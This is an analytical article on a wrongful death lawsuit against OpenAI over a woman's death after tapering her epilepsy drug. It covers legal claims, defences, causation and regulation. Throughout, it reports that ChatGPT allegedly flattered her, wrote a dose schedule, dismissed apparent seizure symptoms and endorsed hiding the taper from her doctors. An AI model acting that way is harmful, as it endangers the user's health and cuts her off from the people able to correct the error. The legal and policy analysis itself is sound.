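OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million people ask ChatGPT healthcare-related questions every day, according to Insurance Journal. The Winters complaint puts the number at hundreds of millions a day, probably by mistaking a weekly figure for a daily one. OpenAI also said that January that more than 230 million people a week ask about health and wellness. Neither figure measures how many people make risky decisions. Wan, for example, would probably have been counted among the 40 million even on days when she asked only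 about insurance paperwork.

Over a year, 40 million people a day adds up to 14.6 billion days of use:

40,000,000 × 365 = 14,600,000,000

If one day of use in a million led to serious harm, there would be 14,600 cases a year, and at one in a billion there would be about 15. Four lawsuits and a few case reports could fit either rate, because nobody knows what share of cases becomes public. Wan's parents found the chats on her phone, but another family might never look, or might not connect the chats with the death. People with milder harm, such as a week of avoidable side effects, have little reason to sue.

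Lawsuits also leave out the people ChatGPT helped. If a chatbot persuades someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, the hospital records a heart attack, and the chatbot's role usually goes unreported. Benefits like this could easily outnumber the harms, but the lawsuits can't show whether they do. To compare the two, researchers would need to follow a large sample of users and similar people who got their advice elsewhere.

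Lawsuits also take time. The suits over Wan, Nelson and Winters came roughly eight to twelve months after the harm. A case over harm from a model released this fall might not reach court until late 2027, so the absence of suits over the newest models is weak evidence that they are safe.

Hospitals could collect better information sooner if emergency departments routinely asked patients whether a chatbot had influenced their decision to come in, stay home or change a medicine. The answers would include cases of good advice as well as bad. Winters's occupational therapists wrote in his records that he had relied on "unreliable, inaccurate, and/or incomplete information from ChatGPT".

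## The legal claims and the defences they face

Most of the eight claims against OpenAI apply long-established rules about unsafe products and careless conduct. The unusual claim is that OpenAI was negligent because ChatGPT practiced medicine and psychology without a license. OpenAI has publicly responded to this suit only with a short press comment, so its arguments in other cases are the best guide to its defenses.

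### The claims and remedies

Colliander names four of the claims: negligence through the unlicensed practice of medicine and psychology, product liability, failure to warn and wrongful death. The full list may resemble the one in the suit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents bring seven claims in their *First Amended Complaint*. Two allege a design defect and a failure to warn under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Two more allege negligence on the same grounds. The others are violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death and a survival action, in which a dead person's estate pursues claims that person could have brought. Adding a licensing claim would make eight, although Wan's parents may have divided theirs differently.

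Other plaintiffs have also used the licensing theory. Bloomberg Law reports that Sam Nelson's parents accuse ChatGPT of the unlicensed practice of medicine because it recommended doses. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim headed "Negligence (Cal. Business Code)", which probably relies on the same theory, since California's licensing rules for doctors are in its Business and Professions Code. A judge in another case may therefore decide whether those rules apply to a chatbot before a judge decides it in Wan's.

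The remedies depend on the claim. A wrongful death claim compensates the parents for their own loss of their daughter's companionship and any support she would have given them. Punitive damages generally aren't available for wrongful death in California, but an estate can seek them through a survival action. The estate would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which are much harder to prove than carelessness. The changes to ChatGPT's safeguards would most naturally come from a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs win court orders and get money back, but not damages. Plaintiffs must have lost money or property to bring that claim, so it could matter whether Wan paid for her subscription.

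Wan lived and died in Washington State, which forbids punitive damages unless a statute specifically allows them. When two states' laws conflict, a California judge compares each state's interest in having its own law apply. The parents can argue that OpenAI develops and runs ChatGPT from San Francisco, so California has good reason to punish misconduct there. OpenAI can reply that Washington law should determine what a Washington resident's estate may recover.

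### Can OpenAI practice medicine through software?

Section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for a physical or mental condition without a medical license. It doesn't give a patient's family a right to sue, so Wan's parents have to use it as part of a negligence claim, which normally requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused.

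Section 669 of California's Evidence Code can help with the breach. A court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the plaintiff meets four conditions:

| Condition | Parents' case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant violated a statute | ChatGPT wrote Wan a schedule of doses and explained away her symptoms | The court must accept that OpenAI was practicing medicine |
| The violation caused the death | She followed the plan and had very little lamotrigine in her blood | The parents must connect the replies to the taper and the taper to her death |
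| The statute aims to prevent this kind of harm | Licensing protects patients from incompetent treatment | Little, if the statute applies at all |
| The statute protects people like the victim | Wan was a patient with a serious illness | She was in Washington when she received the advice |

OpenAI could rebut the presumption by showing that it behaved like a reasonable company trying to obey the law. California grants medical licenses only to human beings, so OpenAI could not have obtained one for ChatGPT and would have to show that it made reasonable efforts to keep ChatGPT from practicing medicine. Its written rule against definitive medical advice is evidence of such efforts, but it also suggests that OpenAI knew of the danger.

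In *Brown v. Shyne*, a New York case from 1926, a woman became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no medical license. The state's highest court held that the missing license did not prove negligence and she had to show he had treated her without proper skill. California's requirement that the violation cause the harm raises the same problem, because a missing license doesn't by itself injure anyone. Wan's parents will therefore need to show that the advice was bad by medical standards. This should be one of the easier parts of their case, because Wan's neurologist has said that taking her off the drug would have been malpractice.

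The parents could argue that the advice was careless without mentioning licenses. The licensing theory adds a reason to judge OpenAI by the standard of a competent doctor rather than a reasonable software company. This would help them a lot, because jurors know what a doctor should do about an epilepsy patient who is losing time, but few know what a software company should do.

OpenAI's most direct defence would be that a program can't practice a profession. According to Colliander, OpenAI argues in another case that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot practice law. But Wan's parents don't need to prove that ChatGPT is a doctor or a person, because they are suing OpenAI, and the same part of the code defines "person" to include corporations. The question is whether OpenAI diagnoses or treats someone when its program does.

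A federal appeals court answered a similar question about legal software in *In re Reynoso* (2007), a California case. Customers of a bankruptcy website typed in information about their finances, and the software selected which property they should claim as exempt from creditors. The court held that the site's operator had practiced law without a license because the software gave personalized advice and did more than type up what customers dictated. The ruling is a useful precedent for the parents, though the operator had also advertised legal expertise, whereas OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

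A publisher doesn't practice medicine by selling a book about epilepsy, even if a reader uses it to change her own treatment. ChatGPT's general explanations of lamotrigine resemble such a book, but the schedule differs because it set doses and dates for one patient, and ChatGPT reportedly revised it in response to what she wrote. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT never issued a prescription a pharmacy would accept and that Wan already had the tablets, though deciding how much of a drug a particular patient should take each day is an ordinary part of treating her.

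Wan's location may be a bigger obstacle. Section 2052 refers to treating the sick "in this state", so OpenAI could argue that California's licensing law doesn't apply outside California. The wording of Washington's own law may suit the parents better, because it defines practicing medicine to include offering to "advise" on a disease as well as to diagnose or prescribe. However, violating a statute in Washington is usually only evidence of negligence and doesn't create a presumption of it.

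The psychology part of the claim looks weaker. California requires a license to provide psychological services, such as counseling that uses psychological methods to influence behavior. Wan treated ChatGPT as a friend, and it often reassured her when she was frightened, which a friend can do without practicing psychology. The parents might have a stronger argument based on replies that interpreted her state of mind, such as the one that attributed an abnormal sensation to new thoughts about time, death and identity. But they say she died because she stopped an epilepsy drug, so bad medical advice explains the alleged harm more directly than bad counseling.

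If the parents win on the licensing claim, OpenAI will not be protected by California's cap on damages for noneconomic losses such as grief, because the cap covers only licensed health providers. The cap is $650,000 for wrongful death suits filed in 2026.

### Design defect and failure to warn

California has two tests for a design defect, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Judges reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Many people use chatbots but may not have a clear idea of how safe a chatbot should be when it discusses prescription drugs. A jury could more easily find that no ordinary user expects an app to praise them for avoiding a blood test.

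The risk-benefit test suits the case better. Once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. OpenAI would have to defend offering GPT-4o in January 2026, when it already had models that scored much better on health questions. The tests by Chen and colleagues, in which short extra instructions made GPT-4o reject most illogical drug requests, suggest that a cheap improvement was possible. OpenAI's best reply is that stricter models refuse reasonable questions more often, and that many people benefit from the answers.

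The parents will find it harder to say exactly what the defect was. An engineer can point to the joint that broke on a ladder, but OpenAI's staff did not write the replies Wan received, and the same model sometimes told her to trust her doctors. One bad answer might be an occasional failure of a reasonable design. The parents will probably have to identify a choice OpenAI made, such as rewarding replies that users like or selling access to GPT-4o without a check for medication schedules, and link it to the chats. This makes OpenAI's internal records far more important than a manufacturer's records would be in a case about a ladder.

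To prove failure to warn, plaintiffs must show that the maker knew or could have known of a danger that ordinary users wouldn't recognize, and that its warnings were inadequate. Before the taper, OpenAI had written publicly that GPT-4o could be too agreeable and that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which is strong evidence that it knew of the danger. ChatGPT displays a short notice that it can make mistakes. This warns users that it may get a fact wrong, but not that a cautious answer may turn into an encouraging one after several hours.

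The parents must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference. A general disclaimer probably wouldn't have, but a specific message about possible seizures might have. OpenAI may respond that such a message would have been a better answer from the chatbot, not a warning about the product. Even if the judge agrees, the point would still support the parents' design claim.

### Why the parents are suing Altman

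News reports don't explain why the parents named Sam Altman personally. Under California law, an executive isn't liable just because he runs the company, but he is liable for harmful conduct that he directs or takes part in. Plaintiffs in other suits have tried to meet that standard. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman liable for "reckless and willful conduct" as founder and chief executive, including disregard for risks to human life. Adam Raine's parents allege that Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to get ahead of Google.

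The launch is a weak basis for personal liability in Wan's case, because it has little bearing on chats 20 months later. Altman's promise in August 2025 to restore GPT-4o for subscribers is more relevant, because without that decision she might not have been using the model. He announced it publicly, so his involvement is easy to prove. The parents would still need evidence that he knew, or should have known, that the model was dangerous for people making decisions about medication, not just that he wanted to satisfy annoyed customers.

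Naming Altman may also help the case for punitive damages. A California company owes them for an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, authorized it or approved it afterward, or knowingly employed an unfit person. Evidence about what Altman knew could therefore matter to the claim against OpenAI even if the claim against him fails.

### What OpenAI has argued here and elsewhere

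Several of OpenAI's arguments come from suits in which victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University say ChatGPT helped the gunman. Those cases are in federal court in Florida, and OpenAI might not repeat every argument in San Francisco.

| Defense | Where OpenAI has raised it |
|---|---|
| The user had an older version that is no longer available | Wan, in a comment to the press |
| ChatGPT did not cause the death | Raine |
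| The user broke the terms of use, which also limit liability | Raine |
| Section 230 gives the company immunity | Raine |
| ChatGPT is not a product | Florida State |
| The First Amendment protects the company | Florida State |
| OpenAI could not have known of the danger and had no duty to warn | Florida State |
| ChatGPT cannot practice a licensed profession | A separate case about legal advice |

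OpenAI's one argument about Wan, that its newer models are better at recognizing emergencies, may hurt it in court. A product's maker is liable for the version that caused the harm, regardless of what it sells later. California normally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. OpenAI's statement could therefore help the parents show that a safer design was feasible. Improvements made before January 2026 are even easier to use as evidence, because they came before the harm.

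### Product or service

OpenAI told the Florida court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If a court accepts this, the strict liability claims fail, because strict liability covers products, not services or ideas.

The best precedent for OpenAI is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product under California law. However, it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that faulty software might be treated like the charts.

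Judge Anne Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using the app Character.AI. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she let most of the claims, including wrongful death, proceed on May 21, 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. An early ruling by a Florida trial judge doesn't bind a court in California.

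Wan's case is hard to place on either side of that line. GPT-4o's sycophancy and constant availability are features of the app, but the dose schedule is content, like a book's entry on a mushroom. The parents can argue that the content was harmful because of how OpenAI trained the model, whereas a book's publisher cannot tell each reader what that reader wants to hear.

The parents' two main theories also conflict. Practicing medicine is a service, and patients can't hold doctors strictly liable for poor treatment. The more the parents stress that ChatGPT acted as Wan's doctor, the more they support OpenAI's view that it provides a service. Plaintiffs may plead conflicting theories, so this won't defeat the suit at the start, but the parents may have to choose which one to emphasize at trial.

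Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says courts pay less attention to this distinction and more to whether the alleged defect resembles things product law already covers, such as warnings, defaults and foreseeable misuse. It adds that a company that wins on the legal question may first face extensive demands for its internal tests and risk assessments.

If the parents lose the argument that ChatGPT is a product, their case would narrow but not end, because negligence also applies to services. In the Californian litigation over social media addiction, a judge rejected the strict product liability claims in 2023 but allowed negligence claims to continue. One of those cases, *KGM v. Meta*, ended in a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*.

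### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that comes from somebody else, so people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. OpenAI cited Section 230 in Raine, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

The Section 230 defence looks weak for ChatGPT. A company loses protection if it is even partly responsible for creating the information. Wan supplied her symptoms and wishes, but OpenAI's model produced the schedule. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI could argue that the output derives from other people's writing in its training data, but no outside author had written a 25-day plan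 for Wan.

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. In Garcia, Character Technologies argued that the amendment bars injury claims against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech (George Mason University, 2026). Conway wasn't ready to accept this. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate" why words "strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted by Futurism), which left them free to make a better argument later. OpenAI has since relied on a free speech defense in the Florida State litigation, and one victim's widow disputes it (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

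Treating ChatGPT's replies as speech would not necessarily protect OpenAI, because patients can sue doctors for harmful advice that consists only of words. The Supreme Court recognized in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that malpractice law is a traditional and generally acceptable way to regulate professionals. OpenAI will argue that it isn't a professional and that ChatGPT's answers are more like a book. The licensing claim helps the parents here, because a court that sees the schedule as individual medical treatment has less reason to protect it as it would a book.

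### Terms of use and Wan's own choices

In Raine, OpenAI blamed the teenager for breaking its terms and cited clauses limiting its liability. It could make the same arguments against Wan, whose use of ChatGPT for medical advice broke the company's usage policies.

California limits such clauses. Under section 1668 of its Civil Code, a company can't use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud, willful injury or violation of law. If OpenAI violated a licensing statute, the parents could argue that section 1668 voids the clause. Contracts generally can't remove strict liability for defective consumer products either. The argument that Wan misused ChatGPT is also limited, because companies have to plan for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI publicly promoted ChatGPT for health questions, so it could easily have foreseen that someone would ask about a dose.

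Wan's own choices are likely to matter more than the small print. She asked for the schedule, declined the blood test and hid the taper from a doctor. California reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault in both negligence and strict liability claims. If a jury set the parents' loss at $5 million and found Wan 40% responsible, the parents would receive $3 million. They would recover something even if she were 80% responsible, provided that OpenAI's fault was also a cause of the harm.

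Jurors deciding the percentages would have to consider how much ChatGPT influenced those choices. Wan declined the test herself, but the chatbot had allegedly advised her to keep quiet about the taper. If her symptoms were seizures, they may also have affected her judgment as the weeks went on. Her mid-January decisions look more like free choices than her February ones.

### Causation

OpenAI's defense in Raine focused on causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that a full reading of the teenager's chats showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors for self-harm from years before he used it.

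The first part of that defence would be less convincing in Wan's case, because ChatGPT only occasionally advised her to talk to her doctors. OpenAI could make an argument close to the second part, since she had epilepsy and had changed her medication on her own before. But a defendant can be liable for making an existing danger worse, and she had told ChatGPT about her illness. What she disclosed also distinguishes her case from that of the Florida State gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned, whereas Wan wrote her plan out in the chat.

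Under California law, the parents must prove that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but it doesn't count if the harm would have happened anyway. By the rough calculation used for groups of patients, the taper would meet that standard only if it more than doubled Wan's risk of sudden death. Evidence about her individual case, such as the low drug level and her symptoms, could strengthen or weaken the conclusion drawn from group data.

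There are two links to prove, and doubts about each add up. Suppose a juror thought it 70% likely that ChatGPT's replies led Wan to complete the taper, and 70% likely that the taper, if she completed it, caused her death:

0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49

On those numbers, each link seems probable, but the whole chain is slightly less likely than not. Jurors don't normally calculate like this, and good evidence on either link would change the result. But the example shows why OpenAI may try to raise moderate doubts about both links rather than disprove one.

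### California's new laws on AI

Two relevant California laws took effect on January 1, 2026, 15 days before the taper began. The first, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't escape liability by arguing that GPT-4o came up with the taper on its own and that no employee intended it.

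Under AB 316, companies can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm and blame other people, including the user. OpenAI's most promising arguments concern Wan's choices and her existing illness, so the company may not have needed the defense that the law removes.

The second law, AB 489, makes companies that develop or deploy AI subject to California's bans on falsely claiming to be a licensed health professional. Their advertising and AI systems may not use titles or phrases that suggest a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Licensing boards enforce the law.

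This law fits the Wan case poorly, because the published excerpts do not show ChatGPT posing as a doctor or claiming a license. She seems to have known that she was talking to a program. OpenAI could even cite the law to argue that legislators had considered medical chatbots and chosen to prohibit impersonation rather than advice. The parents can reply that banning false titles doesn't permit anyone to treat patients without a license. A person who truthfully says he isn't a doctor still breaks the older law if he diagnoses and treats people.

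### The coordinated proceeding

The Wan suit has joined a group of cases that began with claims about mental health. On November 6, 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and another group filed seven suits over suicides and delusions that they blamed on GPT-4o. They asked to have those cases coordinated with Raine because all eight involved the same defendants and product and would probably face the same defenses.

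According to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, after a hearing on January 30. His order covers twelve cases. He left out a thirteenth case on the plaintiffs' list because he had no information that its lawyers had given proper notice. That case may explain why some reports give the figure as 13. Murphy also paused the cases until a judge could take over the combined proceeding. In the meantime, the parties could not file motions about discovery or challenge the complaints.

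OpenAI supported coordination, which would let it answer one set of demands for documents instead of a dozen. Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it. The father's suit was the oldest, and he probably had the most to lose from a pause.

*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, a May 2026 article in the National Law Review, presents the order as a sign that AI cases have grown from isolated complaints into large-scale product litigation. There are more cases, but the order reveals little about their merits. Murphy found that the cases were complex and suitable for joint handling, not that ChatGPT was defective. Under coordination, unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own case and has to prove causation and losses individually.

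For Wan's parents, the main advantage is sharing the work of other families' lawyers, who are likely to seek OpenAI's records on GPT-4o's training and safety tests. The parents need those records for their design claim and could hardly afford to pursue them alone. The disadvantage is that lead lawyers may concentrate on questions that matter less to the parents. Lanier Law Firm, whose managing attorney is one of the lead lawyers, describes the litigation as concerning users in mental health crises, but Wan's case concerns advice about medication. The medical suits may need separate treatment within the group, with Nelson and Winters as closer comparisons than Raine.

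Some early answers may come from federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI wanted the federal court to give way to the related state case. According to Courthouse News, Seeborg accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law and found substantial doubt that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. The federal suit includes the same kinds of product, negligence and wrongful death claims as Raine. If Seeborg decides whether ChatGPT is a product under California law, his decision won't bind the state judge handling Wan's case, but both sides will study it closely.

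## Who should answer for a chatbot's medical advice

The courts will decide what OpenAI owes Wan's parents under existing law. It is a broader question whether the company, the patient, her doctors or the government should answer for a chatbot's medical advice, and few people have publicly discussed it in relation to Wan. By early December 2026, the lawsuit had drawn little reaction, mostly from the two sides and the clinicians who spoke to the Times. The coverage doesn't quote the American Medical Association, the largest organization of US doctors, or any epilepsy patients' group. In *A Doctor's Take*, a physician's column that HealthDay filed under epilepsy, Foglesong Stabile (2026) writes that AI can be a helpful tool but should not replace a doctor. OpenAI says much the same, so this doesn't settle who is responsible when a patient uses ChatGPT in place of a doctor.

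The fuller arguments come from lawyers in similar cases and from a dispute about AI in hospitals.

### The company

Matthew Bergman represents the parents of Sam Nelson, the student who died after ChatGPT allegedly recommended a sedative on top of kratom. Bergman said a licensed doctor who did the same would face severe legal consequences, Futurism reports. The comparison to a doctor needs some support, because a friend who gives bad medical advice doesn't normally face a malpractice suit. But OpenAI controls more than a friend does. It trained the model, could test it on thousands of invented patients before real ones relied on it, and charged subscribers for access.

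The AMA has proposed a general principle that leads to a similar result. It would hold accountable whoever is best placed to understand an AI tool's risks and to prevent or limit the harm (Tanner 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested nearly the same test for accident law in 1972. They would hold liable whichever side can better compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the answer.

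The test favors Wan's parents on some points more than others. OpenAI was far better placed than Wan to learn that GPT-4o's warnings could fade in a long conversation. It was also better placed to prepare the model for reports of lost time, since people often can't recognize their own seizures. But Wan knew better than anyone what her life had been like before lamotrigine, so the test helps her parents less on her decision to start the taper.

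*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the AMA published a framework on October 29, two days after Wan's parents sued, setting out which parties should bear responsibility for AI in care. The framework gives doctors, developers and health care organizations separate duties, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA was discussing AI that clinicians use, not consumer chatbots. Its members also have an interest in the outcome, and *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes their efforts to avoid paying for a program's errors, but giving each party its own duties is still sensible.

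Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said at a Newsweek event that health care providers in most US states remain liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool they are using. But none of Wan's doctors was using ChatGPT to treat her. If only licensed people answer for medical advice, nobody answers for advice a program gives directly to a patient. Companies would then have a bad incentive to leave doctors out, because they would face less risk than by working with them.

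OpenAI's position on privacy also makes it harder for the company to disclaim responsibility. In his September 2025 essay *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Sam Altman argued that conversations with AI should have the same legal protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. US patients have little of this protection when they talk to a consumer chatbot, because the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, mainly binds providers, insurers and their contractors. The law professor Glenn Cohen warns in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026) that sharing medical records with AI can expose people to new risks.

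Altman's proposal is reasonable, but it treats a chat like a medical consultation for the purpose of confidentiality. OpenAI would then have to explain why a chat shouldn't also be treated like one when the advice is bad. It could point to the clergy, who have legal confidentiality in California but, under a 1988 ruling by the state's supreme court, no general duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. That comparison is weaker for medication advice, because clergy don't usually write dosing schedules.

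### The adult user

OpenAI has not publicly blamed Wan. Its clearest statement about users' responsibility concerns Scott Winters, the Florida pastor who survived a pulmonary embolism after following ChatGPT's advice to rest at home. Spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that blaming chatbots alone for problems with a person's own care is misguided. He added that doing so "risks getting in the way of people accessing powerful new tools", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. By saying "alone", Pusateri is arguing for shared responsibility. Altman's essay goes further in principle, citing OpenAI's internal motto, "treat our adult users like adults".

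Medical ethics supports part of this argument. A competent adult may refuse treatment even if she is likely to die without it, and no doctor could have forced Wan to keep taking lamotrigine. But doctors accept a refusal as valid only if the patient can understand the decision, has accurate information about it and isn't under improper pressure.

A phone call in early February is relevant to all of these conditions. According to ИноСМИ's *Девушка доверилась советам ChatGPT о приеме лекарств. Это стоило ей жизни* (2026), a Russian translation of the Times article, Wan told her father that she was cutting her epilepsy medicine. He begged her to listen to her doctors. She answered that they didn't care how the side effects affected her life, then went silent for about two minutes or more, though the line was still connected. Her father kept calling to her until she came round, and he thought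 this seizure was lasting longer than her earlier ones.

The next day Wan described the episode to ChatGPT. She had heard her father's voice but struggled to make out the words, and then couldn't answer him. She asked whether the problem might not be so serious. The chatbot told her she didn't need to worry so much about her health.

This is the best published evidence that she had a seizure during the taper, because another person witnessed it, though only by phone. It is also the best evidence for her own responsibility, because her father gave her the right advice and, unlike the chatbot, did not retract it.

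How much her father knew is less clear. In the Russian text, Wan says she has cut her usual dose by a quarter. If the planned reductions were even, she would already have cut it by more than 60%. She may have understated the reduction, or the translator may have mistranslated "to a quarter" as "by a quarter".

Wan's choice was still her own, despite her loneliness and job deadline. People accept surgery and sign contracts under worse pressure, and those decisions are rightly considered theirs. But the pressures on Wan do affect what a careful adviser should have done. A pharmacist who knew that a customer lived alone, had active epilepsy and was desperate to pass an interview would take extra care, and Wan had told ChatGPT far more about herself than most customers tell a pharmacist. Her isolation also meant that fewer people might object to her choice.

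Her illness could have affected the choice more directly, because seizures can leave a person confused for hours. This possibility matters much more for the day after the call than for mid-January, when nothing published suggests that she was confused.

Winters's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026) and its co-counsel, make a stronger claim about free choice. They say in their complaint that ChatGPT's flattery and authoritative tone "subverted Scott's ability to make sound decisions". That description doesn't fit Wan well. She expressed worry about the taper at least 158 times, so she was still questioning it, and her problem was more that ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

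The advice to see a doctor is therefore a weaker defense than it appears. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* notes that Winters, too, was at first told to see a physician, but that later chats dropped this advice, according to the suit. A person who reads "ask your doctor" in the first hour and "doctors are protecting themselves" in the fourth has received conflicting advice from the same chatbot, and choosing to follow the later advice isn't a refusal to listen.

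### Doctors who seem not to listen

Wan told her father that doctors didn't care about side effects. Research partly supports her complaint. In a small randomized trial published in 2004, Frank Gilliam and colleagues had epilepsy patients fill in a checklist of side effects. Patients whose doctors received the completed checklist had more changes to their medication, and their side effects improved more. The doctors had evidently been missing problems at ordinary appointments that they were willing to treat once they knew about them.

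This is harder to show in Wan's case. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, agreed to replace her antidepressant when she asked, and told the Times he didn't know that ChatGPT had helped write the request. The published excerpts include no message telling him that lamotrigine was slowing her speech. Medicine would bear more of the responsibility if his records show that she raised this several times without getting help, but if she never raised it, he had no chance to help.

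On the current evidence, the doctors' share of the responsibility looks small. The primary care doctor who saw her on January 29 asked for the right test, a measurement of her drug level, and she declined it. The doctor could have asked why a patient with active epilepsy didn't want the test, but patients decline tests for many reasons, including cost and dislike of needles.

### Wrong information and coached concealment

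Advising a patient to hide a plan is worse than giving her a wrong fact, because it removes the people who could correct the mistake. Suppose a dangerous taper has to get past a neurologist, a primary care doctor and a blood test, and each has a 50% chance of catching it. The chance that all three miss it is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If the patient hides the taper and declines the test, the chance rises to 100%. The medical advice is no worse than before, but it is eight times as likely to go uncorrected. (Real checks are not independent, so this is only an illustration.)

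OpenAI would also find concealment harder to excuse than wrong advice about whether a patient can safely reduce lamotrigine. That is a specialist question, and a model may get it wrong for the same reasons a general doctor might, but the patient's neurologist clearly needs to know that she is reducing the drug.

A patient's privacy deserves some protection. She may want a second opinion without telling her first doctor, or may not want a clinic to record something embarrassing, and a chatbot that lectured her about openness would be of little use. But protecting her privacy is different from helping her mislead the doctor who is setting the dose of the drug in question.

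In 2025, Wan herself raised the idea of not telling Poolos, so she shares responsibility for the secrecy, but this doesn't excuse ChatGPT's approval of it.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Winters, says ChatGPT "injects itself as a wedge" between users and the people around them, according to Quartz (2026). This fits the replies that encouraged Wan's distrust of doctors. It fits her relationship with her family less well, because she told her father about the reduction, and the published excerpts don't show the chatbot turning her against him.

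### Would refusals send people somewhere worse?

Someone who is refused a taper plan by a chatbot may look for one elsewhere, but the alternative isn't always worse. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who mostly used search engines or their own knowledge did at least as well as those who used a chatbot. Some patient forums also give more cautious advice than GPT-4o did. Volunteers at Surviving Antidepressants, a site for people coming off psychiatric drugs, recommend cutting the current dose by about 10% a month. At that pace, Wan would still have been taking 360 milligrams of lamotrigine a day when she died. The site's advice wasn't written for epilepsy, and other forums give reckless advice, but a forum at least has several people who may disagree with one another.

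The harm to people without a doctor is a more serious objection. About 27 million people in the United States had no health insurance in 2024, according to the Census Bureau. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that roughly seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT took place outside normal clinic hours. Wan also sent her last message outside those hours, on the night of February 11.

If chatbots refused only to choose doses for stopping a prescribed drug, these people would lose much less than if chatbots refused to discuss medicine at all, though some uninsured patients who are running out of tablets would still lose useful help. Wan had insurance paperwork, a neurologist who answered her messages and a primary care doctor who saw her during the taper, so a refusal would have denied her very little that she couldn't get more safely elsewhere.

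### What regulators cover

Eight states sued OpenAI in October partly over medical advice, so Klaus and MacCarthy overstate the neglect when they call bad medical advice from AI a public health threat that has gone "unnoticed and unaddressed". But the existing rules don't fully cover a case like Wan's.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law exempts some programs, including those that promote general wellness and those that advise health professionals who can check the basis for the advice. The second exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. A program sold to plan epilepsy patients' doses would therefore probably count as a device.

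OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA can consider how a company promotes its product despite such a disclaimer, but in January 2026, just before Wan's taper, the agency was moving toward lighter regulation. It revised its guidance on wellness products and clinical software, and Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said that software that simply provides information could operate without FDA regulation. A tapering schedule for one patient goes beyond simply providing information, but GPT-4o could write one without needing FDA approval.

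State laws have focused on mental health. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in 2025, and Utah set disclosure and privacy rules for mental health chatbots the same year. New York and California require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts to companion chatbots, which are designed for continuing, humanlike relationships. A question about epilepsy tablets that didn't mention suicide would not trigger those procedures. Wan also lived in Washington State, so these four laws probably did not protect her.

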